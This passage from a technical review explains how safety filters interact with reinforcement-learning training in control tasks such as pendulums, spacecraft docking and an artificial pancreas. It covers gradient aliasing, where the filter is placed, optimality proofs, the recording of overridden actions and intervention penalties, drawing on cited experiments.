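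When an action has several components, aliasing usually affects only some directions. Suppose two components must each stay at or below 0.4. The proposals (0.6, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) both execute (0.4, 0.1), but changing the second component still changes the executed action. The learner loses information only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. When both proposed components exceed 0.4, it loses information in both directions, because every such proposal executes (0.4, 0.4).

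These examples use a filter that executes the closest safe action, as an ASIF does. A simplex filter instead replaces every blocked proposal in a state with the same backup action, so it aliases them all. For the pendulum at 0.9 radians, the equations of motion imply that the filter blocks every torque from about −1 to 15, more than half the available range, and executes −9.2 each time. The executed action also jumps at about −1, since a proposal of −1.1 passes unchanged but −0.9 becomes −9.2. Markgraf and colleagues analyse only filters that execute the closest safe action, so their results do not cover these jumps.

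### Making the filter part of the policy

Engineers can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy network. The policy's output is then the executed action, so the critic only has to evaluate safe actions. For this to work, the filter's output must be differentiable with respect to the proposed action. For an ASIF-style filter, a differentiable optimisation layer solves the minimisation problem and computes how the solution would change if the proposed action changed slightly.

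Consider a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in a given state. Let w be the network's weights, a = π(s) the proposed action and u = φ(s, a) the executed one. The algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction

∇_w J = E[∇_w π(s) · ∇_a φ(s, a) · ∇_u Q(s, u)],

where J is the expected return and Q is the critic's estimate of the return after action u. The last factor describes how the return would change with the executed action, the middle factor how the executed action would change with the proposal, and the first how the proposal would change with the weights.

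In the example, the middle factor is 1 for proposals below 0.4 and 0 for proposals above it. Moving the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves the executed action at 0.4. The critic may correctly assign a higher value to an action slightly below 0.4, but multiplying its gradient by zero removes this information before it reaches the weights.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. In their example, a network's output must not be negative. Replacing each negative output with zero is the same operation as a rectified linear unit, a common network component that passes no gradient when its input is negative. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's outputs are likely to be far outside the permitted range.

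With several components, the gradient vanishes only in the blocked direction. Suppose the boundary is flat, with unit normal n, and safe actions satisfy n · a ≤ b. An unsafe proposal becomes

φ(s, a) = a − (n · a − b)n,

and the matrix of derivatives is I − nnᵀ. This matrix sends any change along n to zero and leaves changes along the boundary as they are. At a corner, where two constraints apply at once, two directions disappear.

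When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm does not differentiate through it. The update is

∇_w J = E[∇_w π(s) · ∇_a Q_φ(s, a)],

where Q_φ estimates the return from *proposing* action a. The critic has to learn from data that Q_φ is flat beyond 0.4. A perfect critic would have no slope there, and the policy would be just as stuck as before. A real critic is a neural network fitted to a limited number of samples, so it may keep some slope beyond the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this imperfection can help the policy, although nothing guarantees that the remaining slope points towards the safe actions.

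Other methods avoid the zero gradient by changing how the policy learns or how the last layer works. Lin and colleagues start from the executed action, use the critic's gradient to find a better permitted action nearby, and train the network to output that action, so they don't need the filter's derivative. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, suggest squeezing every proposal into the permitted range. For a range from −0.4 to 0.4, their formula 0.4 tanh(a/0.4) turns 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.9 into 0.39, so the two proposals no longer have the same effect. It also changes safe proposals, turning 0.3 into 0.25. Both methods need a description of the whole set of permitted actions, which a filter that only checks individual proposals does not provide.

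### What theory says about the choice

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. A policy with the filter as its last layer can execute the same actions as any policy in the filtered environment. Conversely, any safe policy behaves the same way in the filtered environment, because the filter passes safe actions unchanged. Both designs therefore optimise over the same set of behaviours.

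The proof assumes that

- the filter executes the closest safe action, and the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that the closest one is unique;
- at least one safe action exists in every state that the system visits;
- the reward depends on the executed action, with no penalty for interventions.

The theorem compares two ways of training with the same filter, so it does not show how much the filter itself reduces performance. It also concerns optimal policies, and Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms rarely find these when states and actions are continuous. In practice, the choice between the two designs depends on how they affect learning.

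The choice of design has no effect on some algorithms, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). A2C uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates the value of a state without considering the action. It judges an action by the rewards that follow and the values of the states reached, which are the same in both designs. In both, it also adjusts the probability of the *proposed* action. If the two versions start with the same weights and train on the same samples, every update is therefore identical. Aliasing is still present, because proposals that lead to the same executed action receive the same credit.

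For deterministic policies, the updates depend on whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained critics on random actions and then updated a policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. With the filter in the environment, it stopped at an unsafe proposal, and the action executed instead was not the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress in the blocked direction.

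Their theory covers algorithms that follow the basic policy gradient directly. It does not cover PPO and SAC, the two algorithms that Hamilton and colleagues used, because the additional mechanisms in those algorithms would need separate derivations. PPO usually has the same kind of critic as A2C, so a similar equivalence is plausible if PPO uses the probabilities of proposed actions, but the proof does not establish it.

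SAC is harder to combine with a filter that is part of the policy. Its objective includes the randomness of the policy's actions, calculated from their probability density. Kasaura and colleagues explain that executing the closest safe action can map a region of proposed actions to a single point, where an ordinary density no longer exists. With the filter in the environment, SAC can still use the density of the proposed actions.

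### What happened in training

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum;
- stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane;
- steering a point mass to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which lies in the way;
- running a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms near a set temperature.

They trained deterministic policies with Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), an off-policy algorithm, and stochastic policies with A2C. They tuned each algorithm's settings without a filter and used the same settings for every design. Each result comes from seven training runs, each evaluated on ten random seeds.

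They also tested remedies for aliasing. When the filter was part of the environment, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. When the filter was part of the policy, they either added this distance to the policy's training objective or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. They tried four weights for each remedy.

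The table shows mean returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. The remedy columns give the best mean return across the tested weights and, for the filter in the policy, across both remedies. The last column gives the computing time with the filter in the policy and no remedies, divided by the time with the filter in the environment.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy | Relative computing time |
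|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without remedies, training with the filter in the environment did clearly better than training with it in the policy on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, which fits the gradient analysis. In those runs, the zero derivative affects every update made from an unsafe proposal, whereas with the filter in the environment, an inaccurate critic can still have a nonzero gradient where it should be flat.

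Remedies reversed the ranking on the navigation and building energy tasks. With the better of its two remedies, the filter in the policy had the highest mean return on three tasks and was close to the highest on the quadrotor. In the statistical tests, at least one of these remedies always matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment. The comparison somewhat favours the filter in the policy, because its result is the best of eight combinations of remedy and weight, while the other design's is the best of four. The results also vary widely. In navigation, where the start, goal and obstacles change between episodes, the standard deviations are around 20, larger than most of the differences between designs.

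Without remedies, A2C gave identical results for both designs, as the theory predicted. On the pendulum, its mean return was −177, with about 170 interventions per episode, while TD3 with the filter in the environment averaged −11.5 with almost no interventions. Putting the filter in the environment therefore does not by itself prevent a policy from getting stuck. The best penalty raised A2C's return on the pendulum to −24.6, but on the navigation task every penalty that Markgraf and colleagues tried made A2C worse.

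An earlier comparison by Kasaura and colleagues also found that neither approach was consistently better. They trained simulated robots with limits on joint torque and power, using ten random seeds per setting. The optimisation layer was so slow on the larger robots that they had to cut the number of samples per update to 16 to include it. Under these conditions, TD3 earned an average of about 7,050 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, with the filter in the policy and 5,830 with it in the environment. On a two-legged walker, the averages were about 2,840 and 3,410 respectively, but this difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

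Kasaura and colleagues also tested SAC with the filter in the environment, which the later theory does not cover. With or without a penalty, it ranked among the top three of up to 13 methods in most settings and used relatively little computation, and they recommend it as a first choice. However, their constraints were limits on individual actions, not filters that protect a safe set of states.

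## Does filtering limit how good the trained controller can become?

A filter restricts the controller's actions, and several research groups have warned that the trained controller may perform worse as a result. Oh and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable, and prove that training behind a perfect filter can produce a controller with the highest return any safe controller can achieve. Engineers usually can't build a perfect filter, so the proof's practical value depends on how close real filters come to perfect.

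### Why researchers expected a loss

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) studied filters that execute the safe action closest to the one the controller proposes. They showed that the safe action closest to the best action is not necessarily the best safe action.

Suppose two thrusters push a spacecraft forward with forces a₁ and a₂, and the return is

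−(a₁ − 1)² − (a₂ − 1)² − (a₁ + a₂ − 2)².

The first two terms favour a force of 1 from each thruster, and the third favours a total of 2. Without limits, the best action is (1, 1). If safety requires the first thruster to stay off, the closest safe action is (0, 1), which returns −2. The action (0, 1.5) is just as safe but returns −1.5, because the second thruster makes up part of the missing force.

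A learner that ignores the filter aims for (1, 1) but executes (0, 1). Gros and colleagues say the size of this loss depends on the problem, and they do not measure it. They attribute the loss to the learning method and offer corrections. For Q-learning, which picks the action with the best estimated value, they recommend searching only among the safe actions. For policy gradient methods, they adjust the gradient to account for the filter. They do not claim that hard safety limits by themselves lower performance.

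In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) conclude that one way of training behind a filter can miss the best policy even when the filter judges every action correctly. In the setup they criticise, the policy draws actions until the filter accepts one, and the algorithm then updates the policy as if it had chosen the accepted action freely. Convergence proofs for learning from another policy's actions require that every action the updated policy might choose can also occur in the data, but blocked actions never do.

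A third concern is that the filter itself may be too strict. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) objected that engineers usually settle the filter's design before training, without knowing what the network will try, and that this can limit exploration unnecessarily. They also proved an upper bound on the average performance their own method loses over training. The bound rises with the probability that the filter intervenes, because they assume the network learns nothing useful from steps on which the backup controller acts.

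### The theorem

Oh and colleagues compare two problems. In one, the learner works in the original environment but may only use policies that are certain never to break a safety rule. In the other, it works in the filtered environment and may propose anything. They assume that

- the plant's dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- a largest safe set exists and is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it;
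- the filter is perfect.

An action is safe if the next state is certain to lie in the largest safe set. A perfect filter always executes a safe action, and it leaves the policy's proposal unchanged whenever that proposal is safe. Any safe action may replace an unsafe one, so both a simplex filter and a filter that makes the smallest correction can be perfect.

Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

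1. **Safe learning.** The system never leaves the safe set, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm's convergence guarantee for ordinary Markov decision processes carries over to the filtered environment.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment.

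The first two claims follow directly from the definitions of the safe set and the filtered environment. The third requires a comparison of two equations. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s. In the filtered environment, it satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where φ(s, a) is the executed action and s′ is the state that follows it. For the best safe policy, the equation is

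V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The proposal a enters the first equation only through φ(s, a), which is always a safe action. The policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so as a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same values, and the two equations are the same. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal in every safe state.

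In the thruster example, the proposals (1, 1) and (1, 1.5) execute (0, 1) and (0, 1.5) and return −2 and −1.5. A learner that records these returns can learn to raise the second force, even if it never learns to switch off the first thruster. This answers the objection of Gros and colleagues. It also answers the objection of Yang and colleagues if the algorithm stores the blocked proposals with what followed them, because any action the policy might choose can then appear in the data. The theorem does not address the complaint about strict filters, because it assumes that the filter never blocks an action unnecessarily.

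Parts of this result are older. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, required "minimum interference", meaning that a filter should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety. They wanted the filter to handle safety and the learner to handle performance. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm that finds the best policy in an environment will find the best safe policy when their filter is added. Their filter replaces an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one.

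Oh and colleagues nevertheless call their proof the first of its kind, because earlier work did not identify the largest safe set. Hunt and colleagues' result concerns the best policy among those their monitor accepts, and a strict monitor might reject better policies that are also safe.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem compares the trained controller with the best *safe* controller. If the highest-reward behaviour breaks a safety rule, the filter will reduce the return, as it should. Hunt and colleagues included such tasks in their tests, and their learner collected what reward it could without entering an unsafe state.

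Few real filters are perfect. Implicit and Lyapunov-based filters usually treat some recoverable states as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their filter from a simplified finite-state model. The model has to allow for everything the real environment might do, so the filter can block actions that would have been safe.

The equation for the filtered environment also applies to these cases. If the filter has no memory and does not change, the maximum is over the actions the filter can output, so the best achievable return is that of the best policy restricted to those actions. In the earlier braking example, the ASIF with α = 1 required at least half-strength braking while it was still safe to accelerate, so training behind that filter could not produce a controller that brakes later.

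Perfect safety may also be impossible. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no action is certain to keep the system safe, and the largest safe set is empty. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances of unknown but limited size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead uses the probability of reaching a critical state. Its filter has an adjustable threshold, and higher values make the filter stricter.

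The optimality claim applies to the policy and the filter together, so the filter has to stay on after training. In the thruster example, the network may have learned to propose (1, 1.5), which is unsafe without the filter.

The convergence claim is the hardest to apply to deep reinforcement learning. It covers only algorithms that already converge, and Oh and colleagues add that the conditions behind the original convergence proof must also hold in the filtered environment. These conditions usually concern the size of the learning steps and how thoroughly the algorithm explores states and actions. The proofs Oh and colleagues cite apply to Q-learning with a table of values, some actor-critic methods and the idealised procedure on which SAC is based. These proofs do not extend in general to SAC or PPO with large neural networks.

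A filter can also make exploration harder. If the backup controller always steers well away from the boundary, the learner may rarely visit states near the boundary that the best policy would use. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists in the filtered environment, but an algorithm may still fail to find it. In the pendulum experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, for example, A2C did far worse than TD3 behind the same filter, although the best achievable return was the same for both.

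### The cost of an over-cautious filter

The spacecraft docking task shows how much a strict filter can cost. In the version used by Hamilton and colleagues, the spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. It has docked when it is within 20 metres and moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches:

v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁d,

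where d is the distance to the target. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) gives ν₀ = 0.2 metres per second and ν₁ = 2n, where n is the rate at which the target orbits the Earth. With Hamilton and colleagues' value of 0.001027 radians per second for n, ν₁ is 0.002054 per second. The limit is then about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres.

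A spacecraft that always travels at the limit gets from distance d₁ to distance d₂ in

T = (1/ν₁) ln[(ν₀ + ν₁d₁)/(ν₀ + ν₁d₂)].

Going from 100 to 20 metres takes about 253 seconds. Accelerating at the start and slowing to docking speed at the end add only a few seconds.

Suppose a cautious engineer builds a filter that enforces half the speed limit. The spacecraft then travels half as fast at every distance, so the trip takes about 506 seconds, and no controller trained behind this filter can dock faster, however good the learning algorithm. The stricter filter does not improve compliance with the original rule, because a spacecraft travelling at the full limit already obeys it.

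The stricter filter's effect on the return depends on the reward. With one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for docking has a discounted value of about 0.079 at the start of a 253-second trip and 0.006 at the start of a 506-second trip. If the reward mainly favoured saving fuel and the best controller drifted in slowly anyway, the stricter filter might not lower the return.

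The theorem also takes the safety rule as given, and the rule can reduce performance more than the filter does. With thrusters as strong as those in the docking task of Dunlap and colleagues, and ignoring orbital effects, a spacecraft could cover the 80 metres and stop in about a minute by accelerating for half the distance and braking for the other half. Under the speed limit, the same trip takes four times as long. The limit forces the spacecraft to slow down well before it could hit anything, and its designers chose the constants to match elliptical paths that a spacecraft can follow without thrust. Dunlap and colleagues' limit rises about twice as steeply with distance, and under it the trip would take about 188 seconds. The best safe controller therefore depends on the rule, and the theorem guarantees only a match with the best controller under the chosen rule.

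Anderson and colleagues measured how much a fixed filter limits training. Their method, REVEL, starts with a simple backup controller that has been proven safe. It then alternates between training the network and building a new backup controller that imitates the network as closely as possible while still being proven safe. They compared REVEL with a version that kept the original backup controller throughout.

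Updating the filter improved performance on 4 of 10 tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In one task, cruise control, a car should follow the one ahead as closely as possible without hitting it. In the plotted example, the car with the fixed filter slowed down first, while the car with the updated filter closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash. On the other six tasks, updating the filter brought no clear advantage, so a cautious filter does not always reduce performance.

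Updating the filter may make it less restrictive, but rebuilding it took an average of 87 percent of REVEL's training time on eight of the tasks. Updating also changes the environment in which the controller trains, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires that environment to be fixed.

### Testing the theorem on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They used its car, which has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the circle's edge, and it must again stay inside a wall.

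The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for computing the largest safe set on a grid. Oh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure, along with a network that estimates the safety value. They built two filters from these:

- The *value-based filter* relies on the network's estimate to decide whether to let the proposed action through.
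- The *rollout-based filter* is an implicit filter that simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and requires the car to come to a stop without a violation.

Both filters execute the fallback policy's action when the check fails. Only the rollout-based filter has a safety guarantee, which holds because a stationary car in these tasks stays safe.

They trained controllers with SAC behind each filter and compared them with two baselines: SAC without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds and a budget of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

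| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None in either task | Similar to unfiltered SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Similar to unfiltered SAC | Similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Similar to filtered SAC | Below the rollout-based filter |
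| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower within the budget | Very low within the budget |

CPO learned more slowly than the others. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, it caught up on the Goal task. On the Circle task, it matched unfiltered SAC but still performed worse than the controllers trained with the rollout-based filter.

Filtering did not reduce the return on either task. These results test the theorem only indirectly, because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy for either task and neither filter is perfect. The rollout-based filter blocks any action after which its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps. The value-based filter makes errors, and Oh and colleagues chose its threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and the fewest violations.

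The theorem does not explain the higher return on the Circle task, because it predicts that filtered training will match the best safe policy, not that it will outperform unfiltered training, and it does not address learning speed. An unfiltered controller can choose the same safe actions as a filtered one, so its best possible return can't be lower. Unfiltered SAC evidently did not find a policy that good within its training budget. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast around the circle often leads an unfiltered learner into the wall, while the filter keeps it on trajectories from which it can learn something useful. On the Goal task, where the car can often drive straight to its destination without meeting an obstacle, the filter did not speed up learning as much.

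### What "zero violations" covers

Oh and colleagues also had to train the fallback policy, which they did for 2 million simulator steps before they began counting violations. That is 20 times as many steps as they used to train a Goal controller and about 13 times as many as for a Circle controller. They counted only violations that occurred while the task policy was learning, so their result of zero means that the learner made no unsafe moves once a working filter was in place. The count excludes any failures during the fallback policy's own training.

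The zero result also depends on the simulator. The rollout-based filter tests each proposal by simulating it, and the car then moves according to the same simulated physics, so the predictions can be essentially exact. The checks add as many as 100 simulated steps for every training step, or up to 10 million in a Goal run of 100,000 steps. The comparison with SAC and CPO counts only training steps, so it reflects how quickly the filtered controllers learn but leaves out the work that went into the fallback policy and the checks.

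Reusing the fallback policy reduces the amount of extra training per controller. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of controllers as long as the dynamics and the conditions for failure stay the same. With their training settings, training 20 controllers for the Goal task would take as many steps as training the fallback policy once.

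## What should the algorithm record, and be penalised for, when an action is overridden?

In the first pendulum example, the network proposed a torque of 5, but the plant executed −9.2. The algorithm must store a sample of that step, and its designer can choose what the sample contains. Hamilton and colleagues list the options for SAC and PPO.

Let o be the observation, u_NN the proposed action, u_act the executed action, r the reward and o′ the next observation. PPO also stores the critic's value estimate v and log p, the logarithm of the probability density that the current policy gives to the action.

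| Option | SAC sample | PPO sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (o, u_NN, r, o′) | (o, u_NN, r, v, log p(u_NN)) |
| Proposed action with penalty c | (o, u_NN, r − c, o′) | (o, u_NN, r − c, v, log p(u_NN)) |
| Executed action | (o, u_act, r, o′) | (o, u_act, r, v, log p(u_act)) |
| Executed action plus imagined sample | (o, u_act, r, o′) and (o, u_NN, r̂, ô′) | None so far |

The penalty applies only when the filter intervenes. In the first three rows, r and o′ are the plant's real response to the executed action. In the last row, r̂ and ô′ are a model's estimates of how the plant would have responded to the proposed action.

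For the pendulum step, the first option credits the torque of 5 with a reward of about 4.1. The second credits it with 3.1, because Hamilton and colleagues subtract 1 for each intervention in this task. The third credits the torque of −9.2 with the 4.1.

Researchers have not settled on one option. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists the choice made in 13 general-purpose filtering methods. Six record the proposed action with a penalty, five record it without one, and two record the executed action.

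### Why PPO needs the proposed action

PPO makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse. This difference is called the advantage, A. PPO builds on the basic policy gradient, which averages A ∇log π(a | o) over the recorded actions. This average is a valid estimate of the gradient of expected return only if the policy itself sampled those actions.

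Suppose the policy draws a single number a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each sample pushes the mean by A(a − μ)/σ², where A is the advantage. Let μ be 0.4 and σ be 0.3. The largest safe action is also 0.4, and the filter replaces anything larger with 0.4.

If the critic underestimates this state by 1, every action seems better than expected by 1. When the algorithm records proposed actions, this error cancels out on average, because the proposals are spread evenly around the mean. When it records executed actions, half the samples lie exactly at 0.4 and have no effect, while the other half pull the mean down. The average push is then −1.33, when it should be zero because the reward gives no reason to move the mean. If the critic instead overestimates the state by 1, the average push is +1.33, and the policy moves further into the blocked range.

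Simplex filters can make the distortion much larger. If the pendulum policy has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the backup torque of −9.2 lies 14.2 standard deviations away. That one sample pushes the mean about 14 times as hard as a typical one with the same advantage. PPO's clipping stops a sample from pushing further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, which is 20 percent in Hamilton and colleagues' settings. Here a shift of 0.013 in the mean reaches that limit. Clipping therefore limits how far each sample moves the mean but doesn't correct the direction.

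*Safety Filtering While Training* requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action. The same rule holds when the filter is part of a stochastic policy. Markgraf and colleagues use a gradient estimate that combines the value of the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one. Gros and colleagues had already proved that this estimate is unbiased.

### What SAC can miss

SAC can use the executed action without this bias. It trains its critic to match the target

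r + γ Q(o′, u′),

plus a bonus for randomness, where u′ is a new action that the current policy draws in the next state. The torque of −9.2 really did produce r and o′, so the sample is correct no matter which controller chose the torque. *Safety Filtering While Training* describes this option as treating the filter as an expert whose actions the learner can study.

If SAC stores only executed actions, its critic has no samples of a torque of 5 in states where the filter blocks it, and can only extrapolate from other actions. If the critic overestimates the value of 5, the policy proposes 5, the plant executes −9.2, and SAC stores −9.2, so the estimate stays wrong. Without a filter, the plant would execute 5 and the resulting data would correct the estimate.

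The error can also spread to other states, because the u′ in the target may be another action that the filter would block. When Markgraf and colleagues make the filter part of the policy, they pass u′ through the filter before the critic evaluates it, a step that plain SAC lacks.

Storing the proposed action fills the gap, but it credits the proposed torque of 5 with the result of applying −9.2 (the action aliasing described earlier). The critic then correctly learns that proposing 5 is harmless while the filter is on. To learn that applying 5 is bad, it needs either a penalty or a sample of what 5 would have done.

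### Imagining the blocked action

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues supplies such samples. It retrains a network that has already had some training and now runs with a backup controller. When the network proposes an action from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes control and keeps it for a while. During that time, the network runs in "shadow mode":

1. The network proposes an action for the current state, and the algorithm adds some random noise to it.
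2. A model of the plant calculates the state that this action would produce one step later.
3. The algorithm assigns the imagined step its normal reward, or a penalty if the backup could not recover from the result.
4. The algorithm stores this sample and updates the network, while the plant executes the backup's action.

The samples don't form a continuous trajectory, because the backup controller determines the state in which each one starts. Phan and colleagues therefore use Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm and the predecessor of TD3. Retraining worked better when they kept the samples from the original training, added noise, and collected samples while the network was in control.

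Hamilton and colleagues attribute the last option in the table to this architecture, but their version differs from the original, in which Phan and colleagues never store the backup's action. Phan and colleagues warn that supervised training on the backup's actions would teach the network to imitate the backup, which may perform poorly. Hamilton and colleagues left their own version for future work. They note that an implicit filter already calculates the imagined next state for its safety check, so the extra sample should need little additional computation.

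The penalty in step 3 matters because a one-step prediction leaves out the later rewards that the controller loses by breaking the safety rule. The pendulum's reward function would give the torque of 5 about 3.4 on the step that breaks the rule, not much less than the 4.1 for the executed torque. But breaking the rule ends the episode, and the lost rewards can add up to hundreds of points. The algorithm therefore has to treat the imagined state as the end of an episode or subtract a penalty large enough to represent that loss.

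The backup controller must also eventually return control to the network. Phan and colleagues use two rules for this. One simulates the network for several steps and returns control if the network would not trigger another takeover in that time. The other waits until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. Both are stricter than checking whether the network's next action is safe, so they help prevent chatter.

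### The rover and the artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated rover that drives to a target past 12 fixed obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The reward function subtracts 20,000 points for an unrecoverable action and adds 10,000 for reaching the target.

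After 5 million steps of initial training, they ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and drove for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update of the network. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points:

| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
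| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |
| After 3 million further updates of ordinary training instead | 78 | 879 |

Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining's concentration on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes, whereas ordinary training starts from random states. The retrained network still needed the backup, since 8 of its 1,000 runs included an unrecoverable action.

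Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so the backup can only switch off the pump. They deliberately stopped the initial training early, and the resulting network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. They then retrained it over 10,000 runs with the backup in place. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a new test without the backup, the retrained network reached no unrecoverable states, and its average return rose from 824 to 2,402.

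This improvement is easier to achieve than the rover's because the original network was so poor. Phan and colleagues also report 61 updates, although 250 takeovers should have produced at least 250. They describe retraining a single network for each task, so the results don't show how much the benefit varies between networks.

Another of their experiments, on a pole balanced on a moving cart, compared ways of recording overrides during initial training with DDPG and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. In one version, the algorithm recorded the backup's action and continued the episode. In another, it recorded the blocked action with a penalty and ended the episode. After a million training steps, they tested the networks without a filter from 1,000 starting points. Every run of the networks trained on backup actions included an unrecoverable action, on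 average after about 15 steps. The networks trained on penalised blocked actions completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Every run also failed when the algorithm had replaced blocked actions with random recoverable ones during training and recorded those.

These failures fit the analysis above. TRPO received actions that its policy had not drawn, and DDPG received no data on blocked actions. But the successful version changed the recorded action, the penalty and the end of the episode all at once. Ending the episode may have mattered most. The reward function printed for this task gives a blocked action 0 points and a good step up to 10, so most of the lost reward came from missing the rest of the episode.

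### Constant and proportional penalties

A constant penalty subtracts the same amount at every intervention. Hamilton and colleagues subtract 1 per step in the pendulum task, where a step earns up to 5, and 0.001 in the docking task. A docking episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the penalties in an episode total at most 1 point, the same as the reward for docking.

A proportional penalty depends on the size of the correction. The usual form is

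c = α‖u_NN − u_act‖²,

where the designer chooses the weight α. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the barrier condition.) If the largest safe action is 0.4 and α is 1, a proposal of 0.6 costs 0.04 and a proposal of 0.9 costs 0.25. The learner can now tell that 0.6 is closer to being safe. A constant penalty charges both proposals the same amount, so it has no slope to follow except at the boundary. On the other hand, the proportional penalty almost disappears for small corrections. A proposal of 0.41 costs only 0.0001.

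This works well for filters that execute the closest safe action, but less well for simplex filters, because the penalty then measures the distance to the backup action, not to the nearest safe action. In the pendulum example, a torque of −0.9 is only just unsafe, but the filter replaces it with −9.2, so the squared correction jumps from zero to about 69 at the boundary. For a torque of 5, it is about 202. With α = 1, the penalty would overwhelm a reward of at most 5 per step, so the designer would need a much smaller weight or a constant penalty.

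*Safety Filtering While Training* reports that, with a predictive filter that makes small corrections, penalising the squared correction gave the best results of the penalties tested. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones or none. They also explain that an extra training term pulling each proposed action towards the executed one has no further effect once the proposal reaches the boundary of the safe set. A penalty in the reward can do more because it becomes part of the critic's estimates of future return, so it also discourages actions that are safe now but lead to interventions later.

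### Why a penalty need not change the best controller

In theory, the best achievable return is the same with or without a penalty for overrides. Penalties can only reduce the return, but a controller can directly output the actions the filter would have executed. If the filter passes those actions unchanged, the controller avoids the penalty while its behaviour and task reward stay the same.

In the earlier thruster example, a network could propose (1, 1.5) and let the filter execute (0, 1.5). If overrides are penalised, it does better to propose (0, 1.5) itself. This argument assumes that the network can propose exactly the right action every time. PPO and SAC policies cannot do this during training, because they choose actions at random around a mean.

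Suppose again that a proposal is unsafe if it exceeds a boundary, and that the policy draws proposals from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

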